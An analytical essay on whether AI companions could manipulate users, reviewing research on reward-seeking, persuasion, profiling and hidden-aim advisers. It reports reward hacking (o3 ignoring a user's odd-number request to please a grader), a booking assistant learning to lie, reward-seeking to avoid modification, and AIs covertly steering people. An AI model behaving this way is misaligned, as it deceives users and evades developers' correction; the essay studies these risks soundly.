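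In one transcript, reportedly chosen because it was striking, a user asked for an odd number. The accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, so the model ignored the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, before and after training that taught it to cheat for reward. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 afterwards.

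This suggests how a motive for manipulation could arise without an instruction like "Maximize profits", though none of it is manipulation of users. A reward-seeker has a reason to manipulate users if their ratings determine its reward. If a careful grader penalises manipulation, the same system has a reason to avoid any that the grader would notice. Højmark and colleagues argue that if there is no grader, nothing ties the system's behaviour to what its developers intended.

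They also distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal, for instance because low scores might lead developers to modify the model. The second kind has no reason to keep satisfying graders once they can no longer affect that goal. The test can't distinguish the two, although the second would be more dangerous in a system as powerful as Omniscience's.

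One reason training might encourage reward-seeking is that it works in every training environment. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy mathematical model, proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that enough diversity can make it dominant even if it is very rare at first.

Suppose that in one answer in 10,000, a model initially considers what the grader wants. For each type of task, it also has a specialised habit that is rewarded only on that type, and it uses that habit in one answer in 100. Each round of training roughly doubles the frequency of whatever was rewarded in that round. After ten rounds on one type of task, both tendencies have grown by the same factor, so the specialised habit is still 100 times more common. But if the ten rounds cover ten different types of task, each specialised habit doubles only once, to one answer in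 50, while considering what the grader wants is rewarded in every round and rises to about one in 10.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, provides a more general mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during training. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This matters here because a general-purpose companion would presumably need very varied training.

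Reward-seeking is not inevitable, though. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training might favour, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. The o3 result also comes from versions without safety training, so it doesn't show how the released product would have behaved.

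### Reasons to stay honest

Even a system with an incentive to manipulate people may have stronger reasons not to. In the subscription example, the risk of a scandal could keep the companion honest, but only if a scandal would lower its score. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to tell a lie that any traveller would discover at the airport, because it got its thumbs up long before the traveller arrived there.

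A system that planned further ahead would take the airport into account, but it would also be willing to spend a week making someone angry to get clicks later. Planning ahead gives it less reason to tell lies that people will soon discover, but can give it more reason to make slow changes that they may never notice, which a companion that talks to its users for years has plenty of time to do.

Repeated dealings protect people only if they leave when they get a bad deal. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports that studies following users over time found a pattern resembling addiction, in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Someone in that position may become less likely to leave even as they get less from the companion.

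Hibbard doubts that competition would keep companies honest, even though he describes his political instincts as somewhat libertarian. He warns that safety constraints on competing AI systems may be hard to enforce.

Much depends on what customers can compare. An honest companion chatbot has an advantage if customers can see which one leaves its users healthier or with more money. If they can see only which one is nicer to talk to, companies will compete on that, and a chatbot that encourages bad habits may well win. Overdraft fees stay high in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model for a similar reason.

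A goal that includes honesty is better protection than any of these, because it works even when nobody will find out. In the subscription example, waiting for a lonely evening added 2 to the companion's utility if there was no chance of detection. If exploiting the customer reduced its utility by 3, whether or not anyone noticed, it would make the plain offer. But if its well-timed offers came to sell with probability 0.70, while plain offers did no better than before, waiting would add 4. That is more than the penalty of 3, so the goal has to give more weight to not exploiting people as the system gets better at it.

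Developers have had some success training models to behave well. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on a set of beneficial traits improved its models' alignment broadly. Its models' scores for these traits also rose substantially between o3, released in April 2025, and GPT-5.5 Thinking a year later. The broad improvement is encouraging because it suggests that developers don't have to anticipate every situation in which a model might misbehave.

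But a reward-seeker could also get a high score on an honesty test. The late version of o3 kept its promise in 91% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. To find out whether a model values honesty, developers have to test it when it believes honesty will lower its score.

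## Could any system know human psychology that well?

Even a system with strong reasons to manipulate its users can do so only if it knows them well enough. Hibbard assumes that the Omniscience AI does, but "knowing human psychology" can mean three things. A system may know general laws, for example that people donate more after reading a sad story. It may know facts about one person, for example that she has a sister and owes money on a credit card. Or it may be able to predict what she will do in the next few minutes if it says a certain thing.

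Knowing the laws of psychology, knowing facts about a person and predicting what that person will do don't always go together. A psychologist knows laws that apply to people she has never met. A private detective may know a man's debts, friends and former addresses but be unable to predict what he will have for lunch. The barman who serves him every day can predict that without knowing his surname.

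### General laws

Language models learn general patterns from the enormous amount of text people have written about themselves and each other. According to TechRadar's *Researchers found GPT-4 could anticipate human responses*, GPT-4, a 2023 model, anticipated the overall pattern of 600 people's answers to personality questions before any of them had answered. But it also invented personality traits when given only a Bosch oven manual, so a plausible pattern from a model is not always true of people.

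The GPT-4 result is about groups rather than individuals. An insurer knows roughly how many of its drivers will crash next year but not which ones. Similarly, an AI companion that knew only general laws of psychology would know that lonely people buy more subscriptions, but it would still have to find out which of its users were lonely.

### Facts about one person

Finding out facts about a particular person has become cheap. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) introduces an AI agent that writes a dossier on someone using only sources that anyone can query online. In a test with consenting volunteers, the agent answered intrusive questions about their family, relationships and location as well as professional investigators did, at one eighteenth of the cost.

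Some findings came from combining facts that were harmless separately. The agent worked out one man's home address from his email domain, which contained an abbreviation of his street and the house number. It compared the dates of another volunteer's relationships and found that two relationships overlapped, which revealed an affair the volunteer thought was well hidden. It also inferred programmers' time zones from the timestamps left when they saved their code.

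爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that the agent investigated about 140 people and wrote an average of 12,800 words on each, for about $100 per dossier. The 89 volunteers who read their whole dossier rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 80% found something in it that shocked them. About 27% thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them. People who volunteer for such a study may have left more traces online than most, but the Omniscience AI would have much better sources than the open web, because its users talk to it all day.

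A model can also learn about people from how they write. *Language Models Model Us* explains that this is unsurprising because developers train language models to predict text, and knowing what sort of person is writing helps with prediction. The paper also reports that GPT-3.5, an older model, could guess a writer's gender with 80–90% accuracy. This ability has good uses, since an eight-year-old and a physics postgraduate need different explanations of gravity.

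Newer models can sometimes identify who wrote a message. *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* describes quick, informal experiments testing whether Anthropic's models could identify the author from a message. The older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in four of 24 attempts, and Opus 4.7 did better. A model can do this only with people it has already read something by or about, which leaves out most of the population.

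A model can infer much less from a name alone. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (2026), GPT-4o predicted 11 features of everyday users, including gender, hair colour and languages, with at least 60% accuracy. This is not very impressive, because a stranger could often guess gender and first language from a name too.

AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants, and lists both inference and persuasion among the abilities AI models have shown. The two are separate, since a system could read people very well and still be bad at changing their minds.

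A dossier also leaves out much of what a manipulator would want to know. It may include a woman's address and her former husband's name, but not whether she will buy a subscription tonight.

### Small errors that grow

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that there is a limit to how well anything, however intelligent, can predict the human brain. They start with the French mathematician Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the state of everything at one instant. It would know the past and the future with certainty.

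They reply that even if nature follows exact laws, an exact forecast requires an exact starting point, and nobody can measure anything exactly. In many systems a small error at the start stays small, but in a *chaotic* system it grows exponentially until it ruins the forecast.

Simple arithmetic shows how a small measurement error can ruin a forecast. Each step multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself, then multiplies the result by 4. Suppose the true starting number is 0.300, but somebody measures it as 0.301. After three steps, the forecast is 0.996 and the true value is 0.994, so the forecast is still excellent. After seven steps, the forecast is 0.77 and the true value is 0.87. After ten steps, the forecast is 0.62 and the true value is 0.04, so the forecast is no better than a guess.

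With this rule, the error roughly doubles at each step, on average. If the error at the start is $\delta_0$, the error after $n$ steps is therefore about

$$\delta_n \approx \delta_0 \times 2^n$$

until it is as large as the range of possible values. An error of one thousandth ruins the forecast after about 10 steps, an error of one millionth after about 20, and an error of one billionth after about 30. Measuring a thousand times more precisely buys only ten more steps each time. A more intelligent forecaster with better instruments can see further ahead, but each extra step costs twice as much precision as the last.

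Weather is the best-known example. Forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but Heninger and Johnson note that after about ten days the simulations do worse than looking up the usual weather for that place and time of year. Better instruments would help a little but could not remove the error completely, because heat makes molecules jostle at random and quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can measure a particle.

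The mathematics of chaos is solid, but applying it to human decisions, such as a customer's decision about a subscription, is an educated guess. Single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some circumstances but not in others. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that it is still unknown whether the brain as a whole magnifies tiny disturbances into different decisions. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, and suggest that this might make people harder to manipulate.

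Chaotic systems are also predictable in some ways. Nobody can forecast the hundredth number in the example above from a rough measurement of the first, but in the long run about a third of the numbers will be below 0.25. Likewise, an AI companion might be unable to predict whether a customer will accept tonight's offer, but able to predict that she will accept half the offers it makes when she is lonely. Hibbard's equations require only probabilities of this kind.

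In some chaotic systems, even the probabilities may be impossible to predict, because the overall pattern changes unpredictably. If people were like that, last year's data on a customer would be a poor guide to their behaviour this year. Some people's lives change this way after a divorce or a religious conversion, but most people's habits are stable enough for a barman to learn.

### Plans that don't need a forecast

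Readers of the post raised a more practical objection. One compared the problem to pinball, where nobody can predict the ball's path for long, so an expert keeps the ball in places where the next flip is easy to control. Another pointed out that a capable system asked for a plan would produce one that didn't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

The companion in the subscription example can do the same. It can wait until its user sounds lonely and then make the offer, so it only has to recognise her mood at the time, not predict it days ahead.

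It doesn't have to be very good at that either. Suppose she is lonely on one evening in five, and the companion judges her mood correctly 80% of the time. In 100 evenings, it will notice 16 of the 20 lonely ones and mistakenly judge her lonely on 16 of the other 80. Half of its offers will therefore come on lonely evenings, when she buys with probability 0.50, and half on ordinary evenings, when she buys with probability 0.30. On average, an offer will sell with probability 0.40 and be worth 4, compared with 3 for a plain offer and 5 for a perfectly timed one.

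Its mistakes make the companion more cautious. Manipulation is now worthwhile only if the risk of detection is below 0.02, compared with 0.04 if its timing were perfect. But the companion can compensate by waiting for two independent signs of loneliness, each 80% reliable. Then 80% of its offers will come on lonely evenings, and each offer will be worth 4.6. It will make half as many offers, which hardly matters if it has to sell only one subscription.

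Chaos might even help a manipulator. Another reader argued that if tiny disturbances have large effects, tiny pushes do too, so a system that knew someone's state precisely enough could steer them with little effort. Others replied that the system would have to keep checking and correcting, because the effect of any one push soon becomes unpredictable, and that people who also correct their own course are much harder to steer. One of them concluded that a nature retreat might be enough to clear someone's mind of the system's influence, but the user in Hibbard's scenario would probably take the companion with her.

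The limit on prediction therefore rules out the strongest version of the scenario, in which an AI plans a person's life in detail years ahead. It offers little protection against an AI that is always present and adjusts as it goes. One reader thought it would be "a crazy thing to expect" anyone to forecast a person's exact thoughts days ahead, but a seller doesn't need such a forecast to make a sale.

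### Why behaviour doesn't reveal values

A system could also predict everything a person does without knowing what she values. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender whose user had separate numbers for preferences and weaknesses. They explain why a real system could not infer those numbers directly from a person's behaviour.

Here $R$ is a person's preferences, $p$ is the planner, or the way she turns preferences into choices, and $\pi$ is the human policy, the full pattern of how she responds to situations. A perfectly rational planner always chooses what best serves $R$. $R$ and $p$ together determine $\pi$, but different pairs of $R$ and $p$ can produce the same $\pi$.

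Suppose a user can either watch another episode at one in the morning or go to bed. She values one of these more, and she either does what she values or, in a very crude form of irrationality, does the opposite. There are four possibilities:

| What she values more | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| The episode | Rationally | Watches |
| Sleep | Irrationally | Watches |
| Sleep | Rationally | Goes to bed |
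| The episode | Irrationally | Goes to bed |

If a woman watches a series every night for ten years, she may love it or she may be unable to stop. Observing her for all ten years would not show which is true, because both explanations predict the same behavior.

Gorman and Armstrong express this with *entropy*, written $H$, which measures how much uncertainty there is about something:

$$H(R,p) > H(\pi)$$

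Entropy is measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty that a yes-or-no answer removes when both answers are equally likely. If the four possibilities above are equally likely, it takes two such answers to identify the right row, so $H(R,p)$ is 2 bits. It takes only one to find out what she does, so $H(\pi)$ is 1 bit. A system that knows her behaviour perfectly therefore still lacks one of the two bits needed to identify the row.

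Asking her would help less than one might expect, because her answer is also behaviour, and people often say they want what they think they ought to want. To treat her answer as evidence of her values, the system has to assume that she knows them and reports them honestly.

Gorman and Armstrong call these assumptions *normative*. One example is that somebody who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. People make such assumptions so automatically that they rarely notice them, so programmers could not hope to list them all. A superhuman AI that had read everything would presumably know these assumptions, but somebody would still have to get it to use them when deciding what people value.

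### Does a manipulator need to know the difference?

A manipulator usually doesn't need full knowledge of human psychology. The environment model in Hibbard's equations contains only the human policy, $\pi$, which describes what a person will do in a given situation. Such a model can predict that a customer will say yes after an argument with her sister without showing whether she agrees because she is upset or because she has remembered how much she values company. Gorman and Armstrong agree that knowing $\pi$ makes an AI better at manipulating people.

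Their own recommender shows this. The chance that the user finishes a video depends on all ten of her numbers in the same way, so the recommender would pick exactly the same videos if someone erased the labels marking five numbers as preferences and five as weaknesses. Without those labels, the aligned recommender would have to guess which five numbers to serve, out of 252 possible sets of five.

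A manipulator can run experiments to learn what people will do in new situations, which is a reply one could give to the objection that it can't learn their whole policy by observation and has to predict the rest. Suppose a user has finished every numbered-list video about engineering that the recommender has shown her. Whether she will watch one about gardening depends on whether the engineering or the numbering kept her watching, and the recommender can test this by showing her one. To make the prediction, it has to identify which feature works on her, but it doesn't have to determine whether she would call that feature a taste or a weakness.

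Even a far-sighted manipulator doesn't need to know a customer's values. A customer who acts against her values may regret it and cancel, but the system only has to account for regret that changes what she does, and it can learn to predict cancellations as it does her other responses.

The identification problem is therefore a greater obstacle to building an AI that serves people than to building one that exploits them. It also makes exploitation harder to penalise, because someone has to say which of the system's successes count as exploitation.

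### A proof that depends on unpredictable people

Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, offers what looks like a much stronger limit. Ismail, an economist at King's College London, proves that a superhuman AI cannot exist if three assumptions hold for the human who plays against it:

- **Access.** The human can read and copy the AI's code, and so knows its strategy.
- **Rationality.** Given that strategy, the human chooses whatever gives the highest payoff.
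- **Freedom of the mind.** The AI cannot copy the human's brain or otherwise predict the human's decisions.

To count as "superhuman" here, the AI must do at least as well as the human in every game and better in at least one, and it must never play a strategy that experts would judge below average.

The proof uses the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Suppose the game lasts up to ten turns, and whoever stops at turn $n$ gets $n + 1$ while the other player gets $n - 1$. If nobody stops, the player who moved last gets 10 and the other gets 12. The total payoff grows each turn, so both players can do well by continuing, but each would like to be the one who stops.

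The textbook solution is to stop on the first turn. At turn 10, a player gets 11 for stopping and 10 for continuing, so a rational player stops. The player at turn 9 can foresee this and also stops, getting 10 instead of 9. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so the first player stops and gets 2, and the other gets nothing.

Real people hardly ever stop at once in long games where the total payoff grows. Many experiments have found that they continue for a while and earn much more than if they had stopped immediately. An AI that always stopped at once would therefore do worse than the average person, so a superhuman AI has to continue at least some of the time.

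The human can exploit this. Suppose she knows from reading the AI's code that it plans to stop at turn 8. She stops at turn 7 and gets 8, while the AI gets 6. If they swap places and the AI plans to stop at turn 7, she stops at turn 6 and gets 7, while the AI gets 5. The AI can't respond by stopping one turn before her, because it can't predict her. She outperforms it no matter how often they play, so it is not superhuman by Ismail's definition.

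Ismail's *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (revised 2023) counts the AI being superhuman as a fourth assumption and proves that the four contradict each other, but that dropping any one removes the contradiction. King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) explains that an AI may outperform people in every game if those people don't know how to choose the best action, can't understand the AI's strategy, or are predictable.

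All three are true of the customers in Hibbard's story: they are irrational, the AI can predict them, and no human can understand its model of society, so even publishing the code would not give them access in Ismail's sense. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the Omniscience AI. Chaos in the brain wouldn't change this, because Ismail's freedom of the mind also rules out predictions that give only probabilities.

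Even where the theorem applies, it protects people less than it seems to. An AI that lost the centipede game to someone who had read its code would not count as superhuman, but it could still persuade that person to buy a subscription.

In the revised version, Ismail recommends that governments control access to certain human data to keep people unpredictable. This would be difficult, because Paleka and colleagues' agent used only public sources. Unpredictability is also less useful against a companion than in the centipede game. A customer who tossed a coin over every offer would be unpredictable, but she would buy half the time, as often as she does when she is lonely. If she made it a rule never to buy anything after nine in the evening, the companion could predict her perfectly but would gain nothing by waiting for a lonely night.

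## Does knowing people's psychology give an AI power over them?

Hibbard's argument works only if knowing a user's psychology helps the system influence what she does. Being able to predict her isn't enough. For example, a customer who never buys anything after nine in the evening is easy to predict, but that doesn't help anyone sell her a subscription. The earlier subscription example used imaginary figures and assumed that knowing the user would give the system this influence.

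Experiments can measure how much AI influences people, and how much of that influence depends on knowing them. An AI could use its knowledge of a person to argue honestly, by choosing the facts that matter to her, or to exploit her, by playing on her insecurities or approaching her when she is too tired to think clearly. The largest experiments mostly study argument. Experiments on exploitation are smaller and more artificial, partly because researchers can't ethically let an AI seriously harm people.

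### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting any data.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with someone who was trying to change their mind, and then rated it again. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. For comparison, some participants instead chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to persuade people by giving them information.

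The human persuaders were skilled and had a financial incentive to try hard. One group was the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. A third group, professional canvassers, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performer in each expert group won £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI.

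| Persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI shifted opinions by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive human in the first two experiments, a coached debater, shifted opinions four points less than AI did on average.

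### More claims in less time

The debaters took a minute and a half to write each message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To find out how much this difference mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues tried improving the humans and slowing down the AI.

For their coaching, 43 debaters spent eight hours using a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and by 4.1 points after it.

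Slowing down the AI made much more difference. When it had to write messages about as long as a debater's, at about the same speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The margin of error was about 1.7 points.

If the AI had won mainly by understanding people better than a champion debater can, it should have kept some of its lead when restricted, since a shrewd remark can be short. But the restriction also left less room for facts. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one. Across the different groups of humans and versions of the AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

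The participants' own ratings fit this explanation. People who talked to the restricted AI rated it about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only about 7 points lower on how well it understood them. Human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or sympathetic listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and these were no more persuasive than the rest.

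The advantage of making more claims may come partly from human weakness, not only from honest argument. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. That last habit is a weakness that an AI can exploit without knowing anything about the individual.

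So a company wouldn't need anything like the Omniscience AI's model of society to out-argue its customers. Any fast model with plenty to say might be enough, which makes the danger more ordinary and more immediate than the one Hibbard describes. But it also removes one reason to believe in his version, because existing AI already beats experts at persuasion, apparently without exceptional insight into people's minds.

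### What personal information adds

An earlier study by many of the same researchers directly tested how much knowing about the listener helps an AI persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The researchers varied what the models knew about each person, how the models argued and how their developers had trained them.

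The researchers used personal information in three ways. In the simplest, they included the person's opinion and a few sentences explaining it in the model's instructions. In the second, they trained models on conversations labelled with that information and nine other facts, such as age, gender and political party. In the third, they gave all of this to a separate model that chose between possible replies. The table compares the average effect of personal information with the effects of other changes.

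| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Using personal information | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times more computation in training | 1.59 |

No method of personalising the conversation added more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as it could. Some psychological strategies did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which puts a case in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. Training for persuasion made one small model 51% more persuasive.

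Choosing replies by their predicted effect is a small version of Hibbard's equations. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a *reward model*, which predicted how a person's opinion would change at each turn. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. In Hibbard's terms, the reward model is a very narrow environment model, and picking the highest-rated reply is the "argmax", though the system looks only one reply ahead.

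This method also led the open models to make only 1.15 more claims per conversation. Across the different ways of arguing, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion, so 1.15 claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. This calculation is rough because it uses a figure from one comparison to explain another. But it suggests that predicting people's reactions helped in some way besides adding facts, which gives Hibbard's view some support. However, the predictions didn't improve much when the reward model was also given information about who the person was.

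The gain from personal information depends on how differently people respond to the same argument. Suppose an audience contains equal numbers of practical people and idealists. A practical argument moves practical people by 10 points and idealists by 6, and an idealistic argument does the reverse. An AI that can't tell them apart will move people by an average of 8 points whichever argument it uses, while one that can will move everybody by 10. Knowing the listener is therefore worth half the difference between the two effects:

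$$\frac{10 - 6}{2} = 2$$

By the same formula, knowledge would be worth 0.43 if the effects differed by less than one point. The result could therefore mean that most people find the same arguments convincing.

Another is that an AI with enough time can use both the practical argument and the idealistic one in the same conversation, instead of choosing between them. An all-knowing companion could identify the early scan as the one fact that would stop its user from cancelling, but a companion without that knowledge that made 37 claims in 15 minutes would very probably mention the scan too. An AI without a file on someone can also learn about them from their replies, so the models in the comparison group had some information about their listeners.

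Neither reading shows that complete knowledge would be useless. An opinion, a short explanation and nine facts are very little compared with what an AI could learn from years of daily conversation. The experiments also tested only whether knowledge improves what an AI says. The researchers decided who would talk to an AI, and the AI couldn't wait for a better moment. In the subscription example, the companion gains by choosing the evening and the customers who are unlikely to notice, and it could use the same words with all of them. A system that relied on timing and selection could benefit a lot from personal knowledge even if personalised arguments were no more persuasive than generic ones.

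The 2026 experiments offer a small sign that an AI's choice of targets could matter. AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But a system that targeted people who knew less would be exploiting ignorance, which is different from irrationality and easier to correct.

### From opinions to actions

A company usually wants people to do something, such as buy a subscription, and changing their opinions may not be enough. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI about an unrelated subject. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

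The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave more. The sums are tiny, but people were giving real money, and the canvassers were professional fundraisers.

The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which is a fairly honest way to raise money. Participants still rated it above the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about, including stirring emotions, making people expect to regret not giving, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who feel convinced may give high ratings to everything, so it is hard to say which techniques the AI used, or whether they worked.

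Members of the same group had already run an experiment in which AI persuaded people to sign real petitions and donate money. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effects on opinions in that experiment were not correlated with its effects on behaviour, and conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act. The researchers tested the slowed-down AI only on opinions, where speed and volume explain much of AI's advantage. Speed and volume may explain less of its advantage in getting people to act, which matters here because the Omniscience AI profits from what people do.

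### Experts who followed a coin toss

AI can influence people much more when it does the work as well as giving advice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to study an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative.

The analysts had to make four decisions about method and then recommend whether to expand the programme or end it. Each decision had two reasonable answers. For example, they could measure success by the crop per hectare or by the yield relative to operating costs (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). Unknown to the analysts, a coin toss determined which answer the agent would favour for each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, the agent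 had hidden instructions to stay honest, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that the analysts chose the agent's side in 86% of the decisions about method, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. About 86% chose an option when the agent favoured it and about 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, so the coin toss that decided the agent's side made a difference of 72 percentage points. Analysts who had already taken a side often changed it, and they were 53 percentage points more likely to do so if the agent disagreed with them.

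The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was only 17 points, and the trial was too small to rule out chance. But the recommendation depended on the earlier decisions. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, the coin tosses alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An AI that wanted a particular recommendation might therefore do better by influencing a series of dull technical choices than by arguing for the recommendation itself.

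Most analysts either didn't notice the influence or didn't think it worth mentioning. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The agent influenced analysts through honest argument, without using any knowledge of them as individuals, since a coin flip chose its position. It isn't clear that the analysts did anything irrational either. When two methods are equally defensible, it can be sensible to accept a capable colleague's suggestion, and Herdagdelen and colleagues can't tell how many analysts were convinced and how many just went along. This kind of influence becomes a problem when a company chooses the agent's position to increase its profits. Every argument could still be true and every choice defensible, but the company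 would get the recommendation it wanted.

To apply Breakey's sunlight test, the analysts could ask whether the advice would still have worked if the agent had explained why it favoured one method. If the agent had said that it chose by coin flip, many of them would probably have looked at the other method, even though the arguments would have been just as good.

The 72-point figure calls for caution because the sample was only fifty people and nobody's farm depended on the result. KIberblick also points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Still, an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is several times the effect that similar technology had in a 14-minute political argument. The comparison isn't exact, because changing someone's choice between two reasonable methods is easier than changing their politics.

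Some influence doesn't require an argument. Scientific American reported on experiments in which a biased AI autocomplete suggested words to people as they wrote about an issue, and their attitudes shifted. Warning them about the bias before or after they wrote didn't help.

### Advisers with hidden aims

None of these experiments gave an AI the task of getting people to choose something bad for them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave an AI that task in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, where 233 participants made imaginary decisions. Some made financial choices, such as which product to buy, and others decided how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial cases, the harmful options included products that didn't exist and products that would make the buyer dependent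 on them. In the emotional cases, they were blaming oneself, venting, and withdrawing from the problem.

Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three AI assistants, and rated them again. The neutral assistant tried to help them choose well. The second secretly aimed to steer them towards a harmful option. The third had the same kind of aim and a set of established psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

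| Decision and change | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful financial switches, 62.3% with the hidden aim and 35.8% with the neutral assistant. The conclusion is the same.)

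The hidden aim increased harmful switches by about 30 percentage points in both financial and emotional decisions. Giving the assistant the tactics did not increase them further. When it had the tactics, people's ratings of the harmful option rose more in financial decisions but less in emotional ones.

The tactics may also have made the assistant easier to catch. Participants weren't asked whether the assistant had an ulterior motive, but 13.2% of those making financial decisions mentioned signs of one when it had only the hidden aim, and 28.9% did when it also had the tactics. Each group had only about 40 people, so these percentages are uncertain. If they are roughly right, the tactics doubled the risk of detection without swaying any more choices, so an AI that followed Hibbard's equations would have left them out.

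The experiment shows only that a written list of tactics added little to what the model could already do. The assistant without the list was still a language model that had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and nothing prevented it from using flattery or guilt unprompted. Because the experiment didn't compare an AI that understands people with one that doesn't, it doesn't show that psychological knowledge is useless for manipulation.

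It is also unclear how much of the harm came from exploiting weaknesses. Someone who follows an assistant's bad advice may just have trusted the wrong adviser, without reasoning badly, like a patient who takes the wrong pills because a pharmacist lied to him. Sabour and colleagues found that the assistant with tactics invented facts in fewer than 4% of its messages. It much more often distracted people from the drawbacks of an option or appealed to what would feel pleasant. Most participants thought the manipulative assistants were helpful. That trust is probably more useful to a manipulator than a theory of personality, and users would place a lot of it in Hibbard's companion.

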